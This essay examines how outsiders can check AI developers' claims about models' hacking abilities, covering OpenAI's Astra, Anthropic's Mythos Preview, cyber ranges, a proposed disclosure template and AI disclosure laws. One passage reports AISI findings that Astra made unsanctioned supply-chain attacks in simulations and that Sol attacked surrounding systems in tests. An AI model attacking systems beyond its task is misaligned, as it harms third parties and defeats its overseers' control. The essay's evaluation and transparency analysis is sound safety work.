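When OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding that Astra was Critical, it published some evidence for the first time. It reported Astra's possibly contaminated 100% on ExploitBench and its results on the replacement set of 20 newer high-severity V8 flaws. OpenAI said Astra got its own code to run on the replacement set much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack. OpenAI was reporting both flaws to the maintainers.

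noze gives Astra's score on the new set as 39.0% and argues that the drop from 100% shows how little a perfect score on an exhausted test means. The drop may look worse than it is, because the two scores probably measure different things. The 100% combined Astra's progress over five attempts at each flaw. No whole number of flaws out of 20 comes to 39%, so the second score is presumably an average over repeated attempts. A model that exploited every flaw in two of its five attempts would score 100% by the first method and 40% by the second. The newer flaws may also be harder. Contamination probably explains some of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much.

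OpenAI's other evidence came from expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a complete attack on the browser. When the browser opened a particular HTML file, the attack escaped the sandbox that normally confines web pages and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control of the system.

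In July, by contrast, Sol had never completed an exploit in OpenAI's long searches of real software. But the published evidence still fell short of the first Critical condition, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI described two and named neither. The condition also specifies exploits "of all severity levels" and "without human intervention". In summarizing its finding, OpenAI left out the first phrase, softened the second to "without a person guiding each step", and did not explain what the experts had contributed. OpenAI may well have had more evidence than it published, but readers couldn't check that.

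OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with a system card that repeated the Critical finding. In the card, OpenAI warned that its scores for older models might come from later versions of those models. The scores for Sol may therefore not be those of the version customers first got in July.

### Irregular's test on real products

Irregular, the security company that had tested Sol, also tested GPT-6 Astra, again in cooperation with OpenAI. Its main test, FrontierCyber, sets the model a goal on current software or hardware, with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

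| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench (long, multi-stage attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
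| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular's results are good outside evidence of a large improvement. It ran both models on the same snapshot of the benchmark, where Astra solved 38% of the challenges and Sol solved 15%, so Astra's success rate was about two and a half times Sol's. Sol had solved 10% in July on an earlier snapshot, and comparing Astra's result with that figure would make the improvement look almost fourfold. The difficulty labels should be read with some caution, because Irregular assigned them by predicted difficulty and both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones.

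Astra found several zero-days along the way. One, in a widely deployed database, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. A third was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

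Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a complete attack on a hardened browser, though both could be true. OpenAI's experts needed only one success, and they may have given Astra more time or better tools. Irregular may also define "fully hardened" more strictly. Still, the first Critical condition is about many hardened systems, and the outside result fell short of the claim on that condition because Irregular tried Astra on a wide range of real products without seeing it break into a fully hardened one.

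OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems in tests where Sol did so 56% of the time. However, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more unsanctioned attacks by Astra than by Sol.

### Zero Energy

The outside test that came closest to the Critical definition appeared on 1 December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed on the institute's hardest cyber range so far. OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical.

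The Zero Energy range simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but not in this one, which follows many of the defensive practices that security experts recommend. The aim was to test whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path by itself in such a network, according to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

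Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of the typical time and cost. Some news reports compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

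GPT-6.2 Astra solved this network in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on it is very likely above 70%. But every run used the same network, so the result doesn't show how often the model would succeed on company networks in general.

AISI was open about other limits, which Thesis9 sets out in detail:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary users would not get the same results.
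- The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding. The test therefore says nothing about whether a model could avoid detection. (Irregular's evasion tasks, where Astra hardly improved on Sol, are a reason not to assume that it could.)
- The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. That gave the models fewer ways in, but also less to find their way around.
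- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold.

AISI will test an outside start and a foothold start separately in the next version. It also described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models are probably more capable than one range can show.

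### Does Zero Energy test the Critical definition?

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the second condition, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets. That seems mostly right. The models worked without human help, and AISI had planted no route for them. AISI also saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before, so "novel" is a fair description.

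Zero Energy fits the definition less well in two respects. The definition requires an end-to-end attack, but the configuration mistake removed at least part of the work of breaking in. It also requires hardened targets, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an unmonitored network counts as hardened. Zero Energy is still strong evidence that the models came very close to meeting the second condition.

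This evidence is much weaker for the first condition, which concerns zero-days in real-world critical systems. OpenAI's September summary closely followed the wording of that condition, so the best outside evidence supports the rating on different grounds from the ones OpenAI emphasised. Either condition is enough for the rating, so it can be correct even if Irregular's results fairly represent what Astra can do to hardened products.

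Zero Energy also checked OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical, and Sol failed every attempt. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, which is the usual difficulty with testing claims that a model lacks a capability. Sol built 166 exploits in OpenAI's Linux project with a specialised harness, which suggests that a reader of the July card would have underestimated the model. The exploits don't show that Sol was Critical, because an attacker needs an account on the machine to use them.

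### Was it the same Astra?

OpenAI never identified which version of Astra it had tested before its 7 August statement, and there are signs that the released model was different. After the two-week training pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work and trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. AISI's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, began on 10 November, more than three months after the statement.

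The later tests are therefore a fair check on the September claim about GPT-6 Astra, but they can't show whether OpenAI had good grounds for its August statement. A company could announce a dangerous ability on flimsy evidence, keep training the model, and look right by the time anyone else tested it. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and its August wording was cautious, but an outsider would need the August version of the model or a dated record of the results to rule it out.

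### The early and later versions of Mythos Preview

Confusion between versions also affected Mythos Preview, even though it had a system card. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's announcement as claiming "a leap" in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published the same month, broadly supports the claim about exploitation. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

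Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. With a budget of 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

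AISI's conclusion was narrower than much of the publicity. It found that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The description that Wiblin later withdrew went well beyond these findings, but it wasn't Anthropic's.

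AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview. It scored 71.4% on the expert CTF tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news, and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts against 3. Some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, since OpenAI had launched an apparently equally capable model with much less alarm. The CTF scores were too close to settle anything, because the gap between the models was smaller than the change in Mythos Preview's own score, which had been 73% in AISI's first report.

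The comparison also involved the wrong version of the model. As Epoch AI explains, there were two, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April. Some of the published tests, including those behind the tie, used the early one. A later AISI test gave a different picture, reported in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*:

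| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The sceptics who thought the models were equal had read the outside test's results correctly, but the test covered a model that Anthropic's partners weren't using, and it understated what the partners' model could do. Cooling Tower separates the versions more clearly than The Last Ones does, because no other model had ever solved it.

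The choice of tests added to the confusion, because both models already scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks people first used to compare them. The gap became clear only on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### Seven months ahead of trend

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and plotted each model's score against its date. Scores had risen fairly steadily since early 2025. The later version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), meaning a model this good would have arrived about 7 months later at the earlier pace. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

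The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit flaws, so the index supports only that half of Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it relied on the number of flaws that organisations reported and on statements from Anthropic's partners. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. This is impressive but doesn't distinguish Mythos Preview from its rivals, and Anthropic was paying for much of the searching. Given these limits, the modest result on curl and AISLE's claims for small models, Epoch AI was unsure how far ahead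 Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

The index is also less independent than it looks, because Epoch AI had to use many of the developers' own figures. It took OpenAI's scores on CTF tasks, web attacks and cyber ranges from OpenAI's system cards. A large part of Mythos Preview's lead came from four tests, including SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's own set of 405 blockchain contracts. Epoch AI gave Mythos Preview 100% on that test because of a remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. On ExploitBench, anyone can download the complete runs of the other models, but Epoch AI had only the results on the benchmark's website for the later Mythos Preview.

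Some gaps in the data worked against Anthropic. Epoch AI left out Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower because AISI had not published the average number of steps that the index needed. The 7-month estimate is therefore a careful reading of mixed evidence, some of it private, and its wide interval seems appropriate.

### A model that anyone can download

Many of these problems disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. On 23 July 2026, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American government assessment of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It compared Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench and gave 95% confidence intervals for the success rates.

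Anyone who doubts the assessment can download Kimi K3 and, with enough computing power, run it on the same kind of task. They don't need Moonshot AI's permission, or its help to switch safeguards off. A downloaded copy also stays the same, so two testers can compare files to confirm they are using the same version. If people could have tested Mythos Preview this way, the argument over whether it merely equalled GPT-5.5 would have been much shorter.

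Open weights let outsiders look for faults such as a poor harness or contamination for as long as they like, though they don't fix those faults. Attackers can download the model too, which is a strong reason not to publish the weights of a model like Astra just to make it easier to test.

### A short and selective record

The sample is small, with only two closed models, and it wasn't random. Outsiders concentrated on Astra and Mythos Preview because their developers had said these models were unusually dangerous. The sample is therefore more useful for catching overstatement than understatement, since a model whose developer quietly underestimated it would attract much less attention, and outsiders might not think to test it. All three models in the Zero Energy report came from OpenAI.

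Readers often can't check the outside tests either. Nobody can rerun Zero Energy without AISI's network and OpenAI's agreement to disable the safeguards. Irregular withheld the details of its zero-days because some may still be present in systems people use. XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, published scores from its own internal test, but Epoch AI could not confirm any further details about them. Readers still have to trust these testers, who have less reason than the developer to distort the results. A shared mistake also becomes less likely when several testers find a similar improvement with different tasks.

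Some outside results also reach the public through the developer. Irregular's CyScenarioBench is one of the few private tests with scores for models from several companies, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that those scores were comparable. Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time, close to the 27% that Irregular later gave for GPT-5.6 Sol and about half of GPT-6 Astra's 59%. But Anthropic published the Mythos Preview figure itself, in a launch post. Meta and Google also published their own models' scores on the test, 0% for both Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro.

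## What would a developer have to publish for outsiders to assess a cyber claim?

When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra in August, readers had no outside hacking tests to rely on. A developer in that position can still publish enough for outsiders to judge its claim. The most detailed standard for evaluation reports covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and most of it also applies to hacking tests.

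### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, informed by comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Meeting the minimum for a criterion earns half a point, and meeting the fuller version earns a full point. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in the paper that introduced the test.

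The criteria fall into six groups:

- Threat: what the test measures, what kind of attacker the developer has in mind, at least one example task with an answer, and what score would show that the model has or lacks the ability.
- Construction and scoring: how many tasks there were, how the developer chose them if it used only some, who wrote the answer key, who or what marked the answers, and how often the markers agreed.
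- Elicitation: the model version, the safeguards in force, the prompts, the tools, and the limits on time and tokens. If the developer tested only a different version from the one it released, it estimates how far their abilities differ.
- Results: the average score and usually the best one, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and scores under other conditions.
- Baseline: how well people did on the same test, who they were, how long they had and what motivated them. A developer with no human scores explains why and offers another comparison.
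- Interpretation: the conclusion, the tests behind it, the results that would have changed it, the progress expected over the next three to six months, the time staff had to think before release, and any serious disagreement among them.

One of the sample texts that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers shows how a score can support a conclusion. In it, an imaginary company tells an outside body in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work and science students with no special training score 60%. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the company would have to test further. Developers could use easy hacking exercises the same way, since failing them would show that a model is weak at hacking, but solving them would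 be little evidence of advanced skill.

### What three model reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two researchers graded the reporting separately. All three researchers then settled disagreements and sent the grades to the companies for comment.

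OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's did no better than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's no better than 5 of 19. But the reports had different gaps. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met by one report or another, so each company could have improved its report by copying the others.

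No report met the remaining seven. None of the three gave an example question, a full account of how staff drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or planning a complicated procedure.

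A virology test shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. The test's designers later ran both models on a harder version, which required picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report alone could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. The designers published their advice after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI was not ignoring it.

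Three of STREAM's own authors assigned these grades, which cover only three reports. Reed and colleagues thought that reporting had become more detailed over time, and OpenAI's 2026 cards support that for hacking, since they give task counts, time limits and numbers of attempts. But the documents that Dreadnode's researchers examined still lacked audits for cheating.

### The nearest things to a cyber standard

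McCaslin and colleagues expected extending STREAM to cybersecurity to be fairly easy. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a cyber version, though several documents from this year cover some of what it would include.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the closest in subject. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its report describes how members test for hacking ability and the problems they face. Developers give their models different tools and prompts, which makes their scores hard to compare. The members also don't know exactly what combination of evidence would show that a model has crossed a threshold. But the report doesn't prescribe what a company should publish about its tests.

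Official guidance is more general. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from NAAIMES, a network of government AI testing bodies whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It advises testers who adjust their prompts or scoring to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. Such a record would be very useful in a cyber report. However, the guidance doesn't cover testing AI agents or interpreting results, and a cyber report needs both.

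NIST, the US standards agency, included a section on reporting results in the January draft it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft also covers agents, but it is voluntary and deals with automated tests of every kind.

### A list of fields for a cyber report

Most of STREAM's criteria need little change. A hacking test needs more detail about tools, attempts and human help than a set of exam questions does, so a cyber report should have these fields:

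- Claim: which condition of which threshold the results bear on, and what the developer means by words such as "hardened" and "many". Meta, for instance, illustrates a well-protected company network as one that is fully patched and uses multi-factor authentication, according to the Frontier Model Forum.
- Model version: the exact version and its date, and how it differs from any version that customers have or will get.
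- Safeguards: whether they were on or off, how many times the model refused, and how the developer scored refusals.
- Tools and network: the harness, any access to source code, whether the model could reach the internet, and how staff checked.
- Budget: the limits on tokens and time for each attempt, and the cost.
- Attempts: the number per task, with both pass@1 and pass@k.
- Tasks: every task tried, including any that the developer later dropped, grouped by type and difficulty.
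- Dates: when each task or its solution became public, and when the model's training data ends.
- Human involvement: who chose the targets, gave hints, sorted out false leads and confirmed the exploits.
- Cheating audit: how many transcripts somebody checked, what they found, and how the developer scored the affected runs. Software can do much of the reading. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the US testing centre's use of AI tools to find cheating in its own tests.
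- Uncertainty: an interval for each main score, and whether it covers more attempts at the same tasks or new tasks of the same kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting can confuse different notions of performance.
- Comparison: what human experts, or an earlier model, achieved in the same set-up.
- Testers: who ran the tests, what access they had, and any ties to the developer.
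- Conclusion: how the results led to it, what result would have changed it, when staff wrote that down, and who disagreed.

The comparison with human experts is the hardest field to fill in. Asking skilled researchers to spend weeks looking for zero-days in a browser would be very expensive, and their success would depend heavily on luck. A developer could reasonably explain this and compare its model with the previous one instead. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that if developers compare each model only with the one before, every step can look small while the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous. Even a rough estimate of how long an expert would need for the same work helps prevent this.

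Developers may also object to naming in advance the result that would change their minds, because they weigh many kinds of evidence together. The Frontier Model Forum considers weighing evidence this way good practice, since a single test will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Reed and colleagues accept this but suggest that the company publish an indicative set of results, which it may later depart from if it says so. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, so it would have a starting point.

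### The 7 August statement as a one-page disclosure

The table below shows how OpenAI could have filled in these fields on 7 August. Rows marked "Real" restate what OpenAI published that day. Everything in the rows marked "Placeholder", including every figure, is invented for illustration and is not evidence about Astra.

| Field | Interim disclosure, 7 August 2026 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion | We cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. | Real |
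| Timing | We tested the model over the past few days and reached this conclusion last night. | Real |
| Condition in doubt | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems. We have not yet tested the other condition, new attack strategies. | Placeholder |
| Model version | Internal version of 1 August. Training continues, so the released model may differ. | Placeholder |
| Safeguards | Off, except for monitoring. The model refused in 3 attempts, which we counted as failures. | Placeholder |
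| Tasks | Find and exploit an unknown flaw in each of 12 widely used programs, with default protections on. We tried no others. | Placeholder |
| Dates | Current software releases. Training data ends in March 2026. | Placeholder |
| Tools and network | Source code, a debugger and a command line. No internet access, which we confirmed from network logs. | Placeholder |
| Budget | Up to 50 million tokens and 24 hours per attempt. | Placeholder |
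| Attempts | 10 per program, 120 in all. | Placeholder |
| Results | Complete exploits for 3 of 12 programs (pass@10 of 25%, 95% interval 9–53% for similar programs) and in 7 of 120 attempts (pass@1 of 6%). | Placeholder |
| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same set-up: 0 of 12. No human baseline, because of cost. | Placeholder |
| Human involvement | Two staff experts chose the programs and confirmed the exploits. Nobody helped during an attempt. | Placeholder |
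| Cheating audit | We read all 8 apparent successes and 20 failures. We rejected 1 success because the model had reused a published flaw. | Placeholder |
| What would change the conclusion | No exploits: below Critical. Exploits for 6 or more programs: Critical. Anything between: cannot rule out. We wrote this down on 31 July. | Placeholder |
| Disagreement | One reviewer thinks 12 programs are too few to support any conclusion. | Placeholder |
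| Outside tests | We will work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. | Real |
| Full report | By 4 September, whether or not we release the model. If we are late, we will explain why by that date. | Placeholder |

Only three of the eighteen rows come from the real statement. With the other fifteen, an outsider could start to assess the claim. "Cannot rule out" would have a definite meaning, because three programs fall between the two limits in the company's rule. Readers could also tell why OpenAI was unsure, which matters because a model that sometimes breaks into current software gives much better grounds for concern than one that has merely run out of difficult exercises.

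Readers could also object that the rule for staying below Critical looks too lenient, because a model that failed on all 12 programs might still succeed on about a quarter of similar ones. They might ask how a rate for 12 programs relates to the word "many" in the framework. When the full report was published, they could check whether it covered the same 12 programs and whether OpenAI had changed its rule after seeing the results.

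### What would an attacker learn?

Most of this page wouldn't help an attacker. The version date, safeguard settings, budget, number of attempts, totals, intervals, audit, human involvement, decision rule and date of the full report don't reveal where any flaw is or how to exploit it. The budget gives some idea of what an attack might cost, but only to somebody who already has the model.

Other details do need protection. If the page named the three programs before their makers had fixed them, attackers would know where to look. A detailed account of the harness could help people get more capability out of other models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) wrote for the same international network, lists cyber test data and adversarial methods among the things to withhold. It suggests describing how testers built and checked a private data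 set instead of publishing it.

ISED also recommends giving different audiences different amounts of detail. In a hacking test, the public would get the page above, a government institute could see the transcripts, and the makers of each program would get the exploit for their own software. STREAM similarly lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing credit if the developer gives them to an independent body and publishes that body's statement about them.

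Publicity can be a hazard because thieves and hostile governments learn from it that a model is worth stealing. That gave OpenAI a reason to hesitate before announcing anything about Astra, but it is a weak reason for leaving out the number of attempts, because OpenAI had already told everyone in the announcement that the model might be dangerous.

Publishing tasks can also contaminate the test. ISED thinks testers need to hold back a large share of their tasks, though experts still disagree about how much. Testers can detect contamination by comparing scores on the published and secret tasks. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single example carries much less risk than publishing a whole test. For tests on real software, the developer could publish a task based on a flaw that the maintainers repaired months ago, because that task has already lost most of its value.

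### Unfinished results and early warnings

Reporters may drop a developer's caveats even if it withholds preliminary figures for fear that they will turn out wrong or be repeated without those caveats. OpenAI gave no figures on 7 August, and some reporters still left out the words "cannot rule out".

When results are incomplete, the usual solution is to publish in stages, and OpenAI more or less did so. It still described its evidence as preliminary on 18 August and published its first results on 1 September. The system card is dated 3 September, 27 days after the first statement on 7 August, so OpenAI could realistically have promised in that statement to report within four weeks.

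In August, OpenAI published no first-stage figures and gave no date for the next stage. In September it promised to publish a system card "at launch", which is a common arrangement but a poor one for a dangerous model. If OpenAI had decided that Astra was too risky to release and had used it only internally, the launch might never have come. A full report doesn't have to wait for a product, and IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers developers a common format for reporting on the risks of models they use themselves.

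The most serious objection is that strict requirements could discourage early warnings. If OpenAI had expected criticism for every empty field in August, it might have waited a month or kept quiet, and the public would have been worse off. Developers should therefore be free to write "not yet known" in any field. The form also needn't take long to fill in, because staff have to settle details like the token limit before a test can start. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM, they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

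This reduces the risk without removing it, since a company can always avoid an awkward form by saying nothing. A sensible compromise is to require less disclosure for a warning than for a reassurance, because a mistaken warning usually causes mainly delay and unnecessary precaution, while a mistaken reassurance can leave a dangerous model available. By that standard, OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6-Cyber was below Critical needed a full report much more than the Astra warning did.

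### A complete report can still be wrong

STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that a report can meet the standard even if the tests are badly flawed. The developer still chooses the tasks, runs the model and writes the report. In the cyber version, the developer would also decide what counts as a hardened program and which experts to ask.

A developer could fill in every field honestly and still make some errors. Before July 2026, Anthropic would have written "no internet access" in good faith for the evaluations in which Claude was online. Asking how staff had checked the connection might have helped someone find the mistake, but only if they then looked at the right logs.

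A dishonest company could do worse. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Outsiders can check a report's arithmetic, compare it with later reports and, once the model is on sale, run similar tests themselves. But they can't tell from the report whether the 120 attempts took place, or whether there were others. The table would look the same if the testers had tried a thirteenth program and left it out after ten failures.

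## Which rules oblige a developer to disclose its cyber results?

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell the public about Astra on 7 August. Most AI disclosure rules apply only once a developer releases a model, and some require disclosure to a regulator instead of the public.

### California: a public report at release

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a system card. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Because the threshold is based on computing rather than ability, the law would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer operations.

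These developers must publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" model. The National Law Review lists this duty among those already in effect. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. But the summary can be short, and the law doesn't require developers to disclose the number of attempts, the token budget or most of the other details in a standard like STREAM.

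The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some hacking. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Giving a person expert-level help is enough for biological and similar weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A developer could therefore argue that it needn't report tests of how much its model helps human hackers. OpenAI's Critical threshold fits the definition better, because it concerns attacks a model carries out by itself.

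A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving an unreleased model to outside testers therefore doesn't trigger the public report. If a large developer assesses the catastrophic risk from using a model internally, it must send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

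A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, both before and after release. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, but not statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

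### The EU: an early notice and a confidential report

The EU's AI Act can require a developer to notify the European Commission before a model is finished. *Article 52*, in the Commission's official text, sets a deadline of two weeks after the model meets the main condition for "systemic risk", or after it becomes known that it will. A model can meet this condition through the amount of computing used to train it. Developers allocate this computing in advance, according to *Recital 112* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, so the deadline can fall before training ends.

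The notification must show that the model meets the condition, but doesn't have to include any hacking results. The Commission keeps a public list of models with systemic risk, with exceptions for trade secrets. The public may therefore learn from the list that a model exists, but not how well it can hack.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the duty to evaluate these models. Developers also have to document their tests and the results, and hand this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*.

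The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Companies that sign it run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, including during development, and complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. They give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Before the model goes on the market, they also send the AI Office a Model Report on the risks and how they have dealt with them, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The Act's confidentiality rules protect this information. The Code calls for published summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

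A model can reach the market in this legal sense without going on sale. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also qualifies if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A developer whose European staff use an unreleased model in their daily work might therefore owe the AI Office a full report. If staff only test the model, it probably hasn't reached the market.

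The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could therefore demand information or access to models from 2 August 2026, five days before the Astra statement.

California and the EU set shorter deadlines for reporting incidents than for reporting test results. The EU limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to BCLP. California allows 15 days for a critical incident, but most parts of its definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

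### New York: the same report from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026.

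Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that New York and California require identical transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The New York report will therefore have the same gaps as California's for unreleased models and for hacking under human supervision. Davis Polk notes that developers will also have to file disclosures. New York's Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and has broad power to make rules under it, so it might later ask for more detail.

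### Two voluntary arrangements in Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to new models. Newsday (2026) reported that, if the developer agreed, the government could vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release. According to Constantin, federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking these systems.

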